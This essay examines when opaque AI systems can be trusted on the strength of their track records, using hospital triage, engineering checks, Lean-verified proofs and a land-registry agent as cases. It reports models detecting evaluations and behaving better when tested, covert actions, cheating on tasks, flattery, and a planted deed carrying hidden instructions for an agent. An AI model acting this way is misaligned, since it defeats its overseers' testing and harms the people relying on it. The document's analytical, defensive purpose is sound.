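The example is persuasive partly because the owner finds out at dinner whether the device was right, and a mistake only ruins a meal. The hospital may never find out that the triage tool was wrong about a man who got tired of waiting, went home and died there. The device also does one small task in one kitchen. If its owner moved to a country with different ingredients, she would have no idea whether its recipes would still be good, because she doesn't know what the device responds to.

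Baron also says that adopting an unquestioning attitude is partly a decision, and that people sometimes do it for practical reasons. Nguyen's novice climber suggests that this is hard, since she keeps telling herself to trust the rope and can't. But her difficulty is psychological, and Baron only needs to claim that a good record would make her trust reasonable once she did trust the rope.

Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron thinks we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan thinks the system's opacity disqualifies it. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

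We trust people even though they are opaque too, so if Fan means that opacity alone rules out trust, the claim is difficult to accept. Mitchell also argues that being a black box should not entirely prevent us from trusting an AI system. He calls his conclusion modest because he doesn't address other worries about AI. Anyone who sides with Fan therefore needs to connect opacity to some other problem.

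Robertson's phrase "sound inductive basis" suggests one way to do that. This argument goes beyond the objection Robertson reports but supports the same conclusion. A record of past cases is a guide to future ones only if the future cases are similar in the features the system responds to. Nobody knows what those features are for an unexplainable system, so nobody can tell whether the next case is similar, and nobody has a sound inductive basis.

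Peters would answer that any inference from past cases to future ones carries some risk of error, including in science done without AI. That is true, but the risk is much bigger for some inferences than for others. We can work out how big it is when everything goes well, then look at what happens when it doesn't.

### From accurate outputs to good decisions

Buijsman objects instead that people often measure the wrong thing when they assess a track record. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a procedure is justified if it produces the right outcomes often enough. But in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so measuring the AI system's accuracy doesn't measure the accuracy of the decisions.

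In one experiment he cites, by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own. After they saw the answers of an AI system that was 86% accurate and had a chance to change their own, they were right 53.9% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters an AI system to help them assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. This suggests that a hospital could end up with worse triage after replacing its triage tool with a more accurate one.

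These experiments show that the director needs a record of the nurse and the tool working together. They don't show that she needs an explanation, because she can measure the pair's results just as she can measure the network's. Buijsman also claims that explanations would help people know when to overrule a system and help organisations find out what to fix after a mistake. But he admits that current explanations of AI systems typically fall short of these aims.

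He also reviews arguments for explanation that don't depend on outcomes. Someone who loses a job or a benefit because of a decision needs to know why it was made in order to challenge it, and a track record can't tell them that, even if the procedure is right 99% of the time.

His solution is to require an explanation of the decision rather than of the network. He would avoid uses in which the AI system largely makes the decision and a person only checks it. In the emergency department, the nurse might choose a level herself, for reasons she can write down, and the tool might then flag patients for a second look. If it flags a woman with nausea and jaw pain, the nurse examines her again, finds a reason to move her up and records it. This would work less well where the tool outperforms nurses by detecting patterns that they can't find even on a second look.

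Ferrario and Loi also treat the person and the AI system as a pair. They think explanations probably add little to a doctor's justified trust in a system, but may add something to a patient's trust in the doctor who uses it. The patient wants the doctor to catch the system's mistakes, so he needs to trust that she won't rely on it completely.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital tries the tool on *n* patients and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the chance of a dangerous mistake is *p* for each patient, and the patients are independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so we can look for the value of *p* at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

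$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous mistakes at about 1% after 300 patients without one, and at about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

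To rule out a rate of dangerous mistakes above one in a million, the hospital would need about three million patients in a row without one. At 300 patients a day, this would take more than 27 years. A single dangerous mistake would raise the number of patients needed to about 4.7 million.

If the director is worried about missed heart attacks, only patients who are having one count toward *n*. Suppose that is one patient in a hundred. A test on 1,000 patients then includes about ten heart attacks, and if the tool catches all ten, it may still miss up to 26% of heart attacks overall. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is only approximate when *n* is small.) Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 heart attacks, or 30,000 patients.

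That is a lot of patients, but several hospitals could find that many in old records. If nurses miss 3% of heart attacks and the tool misses none out of 300, the director has good evidence that the tool is better at catching them, even if nobody understands it. So Baron's third premise looks right for moderate error rates, if the trials were fair.

### Very rare failures

Engineers ran into the limits of this method long before anyone wanted to use it on neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing can't establish failure rates as low as those required of software that controls aircraft, where the target might be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, which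 is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

They also rejected two shortcuts. One is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend, but this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the programs' outputs by vote. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but engineers can't confirm independence by testing at such low failure rates. A hospital that ran three triage networks from different companies would face the same problem, especially if the companies trained them on similar records.

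Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. In a simple version of the calculation, someone starts with no idea of the failure rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After she has seen *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next *m* trials will all succeed is

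$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If *m* equals *n*, this is about one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of getting through another year, much less than most people would guess. Someone with strong prior reasons to expect high reliability would get a better figure, but it would depend mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and didn't think any of them could provide the confidence that the track record doesn't.

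A triage network that disagrees with doctors about 4% of patients makes enough mistakes to measure easily. The 1993 results matter more for rare and terrible mistakes, and for systems that do an enormous amount of work. If a company's AI agents carried out ten million tasks a day, and one task in a million ended with an agent attacking somebody else's computers, there would be about ten attacks a day. No company is likely to run three million long, realistic tasks before a release to rule out that failure rate.

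After release, users would run three million tasks in only a few hours. Heavy use could therefore provide the evidence that testing can't, but only if somebody notices the failures, and other people would bear the risk in the meantime.

### When the next case is not like the last

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, the test cases resemble those in actual use, the system stays the same, and the evaluator can tell success from failure, but each of these assumptions can be false for learned models.

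Trials are not independent if they share something that affects the result. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 test visits are ten visits each by 300 patients, and the network always treats the same patient in the same way. The record then contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. AI agents can also influence one another while they work, as OpenAI's did on their message board, so their 1,200 or so runs provided far fewer than 1,200 separate pieces of evidence about how the model behaves.

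A good track record at one hospital can be poor evidence of how well an AI system will work at another. John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using more than 158,000 images from three American hospital systems. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), reports that in three out of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on images from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% from the others, so recognising the hospital system was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

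Durán and Jongsma make the same point about Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Sometimes the change is one that nobody thought to test. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Drivers had covered many miles by then, but driving in daylight doesn't test how the software responds to the moon.

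In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its tests before the release had looked good and that a sample of users had liked the new version, although some expert testers had thought that something felt slightly off. People who had used ChatGPT for months had a long record of how a different model behaved. A chatbot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, as happened a few weeks later when somebody edited Grok's system prompt.

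*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* suggests treating trustworthiness as something that can change over time, and raises the question of how our degree of confidence can keep up. The director's simplest answer may be a contract that forbids updates without notice. She would then have to decide how much of the old record to carry over to each new version. She can keep all of it if the company has only corrected a spelling mistake on the screen, but if it has retrained the network, she should probably start testing again and treat the old results as a reason for mild optimism.

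**Evaluation awareness.** A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately used software that detected an official emissions test and reduced a car's emissions during the test. A learned model can develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or doing badly in a test on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they thought they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this belief made the models behave better. Some of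 the fall may therefore have occurred only because the models thought they were being tested, and we can't tell from the results how much.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it judges to be real and never in those it judges to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of them. Its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 22%. If it did pass them all, the rule of three would put its rate of misbehaviour below 1%, though its real rate is 5%. If it recognised every test, three million clean tests would be no better evidence than 300.

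A model can also mistake a real situation for an exercise. When Anthropic's models attacked real companies, some of them had reasoned that the companies must be part of an exercise. A model that behaves well when it thinks a situation is real would still be dangerous if it often made this mistake.

A model's track record depends on how success is measured. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

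A model's success rate depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 20. (These are not METR's figures.) If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50%. If any correct final result counts as success, the rate could be as high as 70%. If the 20 cheating attempts are excluded, it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. All three methods can be defended. Someone who wants to know what the model will do for a customer may prefer the first, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means may prefer the second. The figures also depend on detecting the cheating, since undetected cheating is recorded as honest success.

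The triage company has a milder version of this problem. If it scores its network by how often the network agrees with the doctors, the network will get an excellent record even if it has learned their mistakes.

### What an explanation would add

Suppose two triage networks have the same clean record on 3,000 patients. One responds to the symptoms and vital signs of a heart attack. The other responds to capital letters, because ambulance crews at this hospital type their notes in capitals and the patients they bring in are usually the sickest. When the ambulance service buys new software that doesn't write in capitals, the second network will start missing heart attacks. Testing on old records would not have distinguished the two networks unless someone had thought to test for capital letters. An explanation of what each network responds to could have revealed the difference before anyone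 was harmed.

Something like this happened in Zech's study. Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the corners of the images, where X-rays carry markers that vary from hospital to hospital. A doctor can recognize that a marker is no sign of pneumonia, and that the next hospital may use a different one, without following the network's arithmetic.

Looking inside a model may also help with evaluation awareness. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a language model to write code in one style when it detected signs of a test and in another when it detected signs of real use. When they altered its activations to suppress its internal signs of being in a test, the model returned to the style it used outside tests, even if the prompt contained a clue that this was a test. Testers could use the same method to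 get a record that better reflects how a model behaves in use. However, Hua's team had deliberately trained the model to behave differently in tests, and a harmless habit of style may be easier to bring out than a tendency to deceive.

The argument from similarity partly supports Fan's objection. A record never shows by itself that the next case will be like the earlier ones, so the director needs some further reason to think so. An explanation could provide that reason, but so could testing the tool on a random sample of her own hospital's patients, because the test cases will then resemble the cases in use, whatever the network responds to. She can also refuse updates and have doctors measure success by what later happened to the patients.

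The director can also keep checking the tool. Suppose a doctor independently assesses one patient in 50, which is six a day. If the rate of dangerous mistakes jumped to 10%, the doctor would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one within a week, without needing any explanation of the network. During that week, about 210 patients would get a dangerously wrong level. An explanation that revealed the network's dependence on capital letters might have prevented those errors, which is a strong reason to want one. But the director can reasonably rely on the tool without an explanation, as long as its mistakes are common enough to measure and its patients don't change too quickly. Robertson and Baron seem to be right about such cases.

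A good track record is weaker evidence about a capable language model that can often tell when someone is testing it. Random samples and regular checks work only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being checked. Testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by replaying real tasks, but each new model may be better at spotting the difference. Once a model can spot it, a record of good behaviour needs support from another kind of evidence, and evidence from inside the model is an obvious candidate. Testers wouldn't need to explain everything the model does, but they would need to find out whether it is treating their tests as tests and how it behaves when it isn't.

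## Deciding how far to rely on AI when the stakes are high

The medical director may never learn exactly how often the triage tool is wrong, but she still has to tell the nurses when to follow it. Her goal is what John Lee and Katrina See called "appropriate reliance" in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do. Otherwise people trust it too much and use it where it fails, or trust it too little and ignore it where it would help.

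*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites this work for a standard that many experiments now use: people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

A nurse can't follow this standard when deciding whether to accept advice, because she would already have to know if the advice was correct. Suppose the tool puts a man with a twisted ankle at level four, the nurse finds nothing to worry about and agrees, and he turns out to have a blood clot that nobody could have suspected. Under the standard, this is over-reliance, but her decision was reasonable given what she knew. Someone deciding in advance can appropriately rely on a system when it is likely enough to be right for the stakes. The experimenters' standard is more useful for judging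 how well someone has done over many cases.

### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of the experiments counted every wrong answer that followed wrong advice as over-reliance. Suppose a nurse and an AI tool independently assign a woman with a heart attack to triage level four, which is not urgent enough. This method would count the nurse's error as over-reliance, although the nurse would have made the same mistake without the tool.

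Ten other experiments used a pair of measures from Max Schemmer and colleagues. Each participant answers alone, then sees the AI system's advice and may change her answer. The measures cover only the cases in which either she or the system was right at first, but not both:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times she switched to the correct advice}}{\text{times she was wrong and the advice was correct}}$$

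$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times she kept her correct answer}}{\text{times she was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

A nurse who always follows the tool scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. To score well on both, a nurse must tell good advice from bad. The measures leave out cases where the nurse and the tool make the same mistake. These may be the most dangerous cases, because no disagreement prompts the nurse to look again.

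A trust questionnaire can't replace these measures. Two nurses might both rate their trust in the tool at six out of seven, even though one follows it every time and the other overrules it whenever a patient looks worse than the tool suggests. Their ratings describe their overall trust in the tool, but appropriate reliance depends on what they do in each case. Everett and colleagues add that many questionnaires mix questions about whether people trust an AI system with questions about whether it is reliable, so it is unclear even which attitude they measure.

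People may also rely heavily on something they say they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's answers but used it a lot because it was private and always available. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how a survey of trust could mislead a university about where its students go for help.

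Good scores for reliance don't show that the reliance was warranted either. Karnatak and colleagues point out that someone may accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence or because the answer sounded confident. The score would be the same in both cases, but someone who judges answers by how confident they sound will do badly once the system starts making confident mistakes.

### When to check an output

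Checking everything would waste much of the time that AI saves. Suppose an engineering firm has an AI system write the specifications for custom turbine parts. A wrong specification costs the firm $1,000,000. An engineer can check a specification for $2,000, and she catches 80% of errors. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *c* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *K* the cost of checking. The check is worth its cost on average if

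$$p \times c \times L > K$$

If the system makes an error in 0.5% of specifications, a check prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $4,000, so the firm should pay the $2,000 it costs. If the error rate is 0.1%, the check prevents an average loss of only $800 and isn't worth buying. The break-even error rate is 0.25%. But if a wrong part would cost ten times as much, the check prevents an average loss of $8,000 even at an error rate of 0.1%.

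The rule only covers whether to check the system's output, but the firm can also decline to use the system. At an error rate of 0.5%, the firm loses an average of $5,000 on each unchecked specification. A checked one costs it an average of $3,000, which is $2,000 for the check and $1,000 for the errors it misses. If an engineer could write an equally good specification herself, almost without error, for an extra $2,500, the firm would do better without AI.

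The firm will rarely know the error rate, *p*. Suppose its engineers think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 0.29%, so a check prevents an average loss of $2,320 and is worth paying for, even though it would not be at the more likely rate. Early checks also help the firm learn which rate is correct. A cautious firm might keep checking until the upper bound on the error rate falls below 0.25%, which by the rule of three takes about 1,200 specifications without an error.

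Suppose 10,000 firms order the same standard part using the same model, so any mistake it makes affects all of them. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1% and a mistake would cost each firm $800,000, each firm's average loss is $800, and no firm has reason to spend $2,000 on a check to prevent it. But one check whose result reached every firm would prevent an average loss of $8 million. The developer, a trade association or a regulator should therefore pay for that check. If the errors were independent, each check would protect only one firm, and the number of firms wouldn't matter.

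**When the harm is irreversible.** If nobody can undo a mistake, finding it later is worth much less, so the check has to come first. An advance check is worth less if the firm can usually find a bad specification before the factory makes the part. A mistake might then cost only $100,000, and even at an error rate of 0.5%, the check would prevent an average loss of only $400. Averages can be a poor guide to irreversible harm. A loss that would bankrupt the firm matters more than the same amount spread over a hundred years. Money that a hospital saves by skipping checks doesn't compensate a patient who dies, so the director may reasonably limit the risk to any one patient even if the average looks acceptable.

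### How doctors use AI advice

The 80% in this example is invented, and real reviewers may catch far fewer errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

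Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They did not defer to CORA blindly, since they switched to its answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

In the paper, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reviewing it reached the right answer in 31 of these, about a third. They also reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. CORA alone would therefore have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors who reviewed it. But these were exam questions for which CORA had found enough relevant material, so the result doesn't show that a clinic should rely on CORA alone.

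The doctors resisted wrong advice much less often when a citation seemed to support it. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random.

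Giving weight to the citations was still reasonable. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But evidence that is usually right will sometimes mislead people, and reviewers are least likely to catch CORA's most convincing mistakes.

Planted errors allow a fairer test of how bad advice affects people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI training. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult ordinary suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's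 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group offered ordinary suggestions and 73.3% in the group offered flawed ones.

The training didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial only compared flawed suggestions with good ones, so it doesn't show that doctors did worse with flawed suggestions than they would have done alone. A tool that is wrong in half its cases would also be unusual. Doctors might be less suspicious of one that is wrong once in a thousand, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors.

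The results of other studies can look more reassuring without showing how well doctors would catch a model's mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in only 0.6% of observations, which is good news for patients. In the study of CORA, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.1% of decisions. Both figures count all cases, including the many where the advice was right. If a model is seldom wrong, its users will seldom be misled, even if they accept all its advice.

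*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system at the task, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. The models in those experiments are now old, but a better model outperforms people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where the combination tended to fall short.

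### Does showing the reasoning help?

A chatbot that shows how it reached an answer gives its user something to examine. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry that it may instead discourage users from examining the answer. A chain of thought reads like a person working carefully through a problem, so users may conclude that the system can reason. If they also believe it knows more than they do, they may defer to it. Lack and colleagues don't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference, and they ran no experiment to test whether it does.

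Experiments on other kinds of explanation partly support the worry. Chanda's team cites a study in which citations made people trust a language model's answers more, even when the citations were random. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, several common kinds of explanation made no difference to whether people relied on AI appropriately.

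The argument a model gives for its answer is most useful when the reader can check it without relying on the model. If the triage tool writes that a patient's pulse is normal, the nurse can take his pulse herself. But if it writes that his symptoms "do not fit a cardiac pattern", she may only be able to judge whether this sounds right.

### When a human reviewer helps

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if she catches enough errors, soon enough, to justify the cost of the review. Suppose the engineer catches 34% of the errors in turbine specifications, about the share that the doctors caught with CORA. At an error rate of 0.5%, her check prevents an average loss of $1,700, so it no longer justifies its $2,000 cost, though the firm might still believe it was being careful by paying for it.

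Reviewers also reject correct answers, and the simple rule doesn't account for this. In the study of CORA, the doctors caught 31 errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA had been right. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the review did more harm than good. Before counting the doctors' time, the review was worthwhile if missing one of CORA's errors did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting one of its correct answers.

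In triage, wrongly moving a patient down the queue is usually more dangerous than wrongly moving one up. The hospital might therefore let the nurse move patients up on her own judgement but require a doctor's agreement before she moves anyone down. She could then catch dangerous errors without being able to undo the tool's correct warnings alone.

A reviewer helps most when she has evidence the system didn't use. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which nobody typed into the AI tool. A colleague who reads only the tool's summary could judge it by little except how plausible it sounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to verify, so review tends to weaken on tasks where users can't easily check the output.

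Expertise also helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not enough to depend on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

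How the hospital organises the review may matter as much as who does it. Raees and Papangelis found that designs which make people think before they accept advice, such as by asking for their own answer first, tended to improve reliance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each suggestion, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light presumably helped them focus on the suggestions that most needed checking, but it would have misled them wherever the three models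 made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Human review does little to prevent harm from an action the reviewer can't stop. If an AI agent sends a thousand letters and a clerk reads the log the next morning, she can only apologise for the bad ones and stop the next batch. A nurse who has four seconds to review each patient's case can't realistically stop a bad decision either, so requiring her signature would mainly give the hospital someone to blame.

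### Checking a proof instead of trusting its producer

Sometimes an output can be checked so well that its producer's reliability hardly matters. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

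Lean works much like proof checkers for software, with a theorem and its definitions in place of a program and its specification. If Lean accepts the complete proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions and Lean's basic assumptions, unless the checker has a fault. This holds whether a famous mathematician, a dishonest company or an unreliable model wrote the proof.

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the formal theorem means what people think it means. The Goldbach conjecture, which has no known proof, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof of the resulting statement, because every even number above two is the sum of two odd numbers. A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though she can skip the proof, which may be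 hundreds of times longer.

A proof checked in Lean also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying article is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians might have good reason to believe the theorem but not the written argument.

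Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or whose ideas it uses. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems in August, all with complete Lean proofs. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI's description of the proofs' originality could therefore be wrong even if every proof is valid.

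More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, so readers have to check the arguments themselves or rely on someone who has. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the release, but that figure can't be treated as an error rate because nobody could have read the rest carefully in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

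Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. As an invented example, suppose the model correctly solves 400 of the 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,600, which is 72. About 15% of the 472 apparent solutions are then wrong, even though the model wrote convincing wrong proofs for less than 2% of all the problems. A reader can't estimate that 15% without knowing about the failures. For a theorem with a Lean proof, the failures don't matter, because the proof is just as good however many times the model failed first.

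Readers have still less to go on when a company withholds a proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, outsiders have only the word of OpenAI and the committee, which has said it wants to be convinced of the proof first.

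This method works well when people can specify exactly what counts as a correct answer, and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a hospital can let any model draw up its staff rota and use a short program to confirm that every shift has enough nurses and nobody works two nights in a row, but no such program can confirm that a patient belongs at level four.

### The triage tool

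The director's decision about the triage tool therefore depends mostly on the learned model. She needs to know how often it misses heart attacks and other emergencies among her own patients. The code has to show the right result on the right screen, and the company has to warn her about faults and updates, but neither can make up for an inaccurate model.

She could first run the tool for about 100 days without showing the nurses its answers. That would give her about 300 heart attack cases to judge it by, as long as doctors also follow up the patients who went home. She should look separately at the results for women, children and elderly patients, since the tool could do well on average but badly for one group. If it does well, a second trial should measure how the nurses perform when they use it.

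The checking rule can then help her decide which patients a doctor should see again. Suppose the tool misses 3% of heart attacks, or about one every 11 days, and puts 150 patients a day at level four or five. If a five-minute check catches 60% of the misses, rechecking all these patients takes about 230 hours of a doctor's time per heart attack caught. Suppose also that 30 of the 150 have chest pain, jaw pain, nausea or breathlessness, and that this group accounts for 80% of the missed heart attacks. Rechecking only them takes about 58 hours per heart attack caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the doctor could do for patients in that time.

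The director should refuse the tool if it misses more emergencies than her nurses do and the recheck can't make up the difference. She should also refuse it if the company won't allow a local trial or promise notice of updates, because she couldn't know how the current version performs. An honest company with a good tool might decline these terms for commercial reasons, but she would still lack that evidence.

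### AI-written code in a safety system

Suppose a learned model writes the software that shuts off a radiotherapy machine when a patient has received the prescribed dose. Trust in the code matters most here, because the model makes no decisions while the machine runs. If the engineers can show that the code is correct, they don't need to trust the model.

They should ask for a short specification written by people, including a medical physicist, and a proof that the program meets it. They should also test what happens when a sensor fails or gives an impossible reading, since the proof may hold only if the sensors work. The manufacturer can spread the cost over every machine it sells, so even an expensive proof may cost little per patient. The model's record of writing good software is a reason to expect fewer faults, but it can't show that this program is safe enough, because the acceptable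 failure rate is far too low to confirm by testing.

The hospital also needs a separate device that cuts the beam if the software fails. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes a radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had relied on software for some safety functions that an earlier model, the Therac-20, performed with independent hardware. The Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its hardware prevented any overdose. Although people wrote that software, independent safety hardware is at least as relevant to AI.

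The hospital should refuse the machine if nobody can say precisely what the software must do, or if everyone who vouches for it is relying on a model's review of its own work. It should also refuse if the software is the only safeguard against an overdose, however good the proof is.

### An agent with access to public records

An agent that works on public records can do harm in more ways than a triage tool. Suppose a county land registry wants an AI agent to answer questions about property ownership and to correct entries when people send in new documents. If the agent can only read public records, the registry mainly risks giving wrong answers. It can limit that risk by linking every answer to the original entry.

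If the agent can also change entries, its learned model matters a great deal, but evidence about the model is hard to get. Someone might send in a deed with hidden instructions for the agent to transfer a house, and no test can include every such trick. The registry should therefore rely as much as it can on code that limits what the agent can do. For example, the agent could prepare changes in a separate copy of the register, and a program that the agent can't alter could hold each change until a clerk has compared it with the deed.

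If the agent handles 20,000 changes a day with an error rate of 0.1%, it will make 20 wrong changes a day, and if nobody notices for a month, the register will contain about 600. Some owners may have sold or borrowed against the wrong property by then, so restoring the old entries won't undo all the harm. The registry could let the agent correct spelling mistakes in street names on its own while clerks check a random sample, but require approval for any change of owner.

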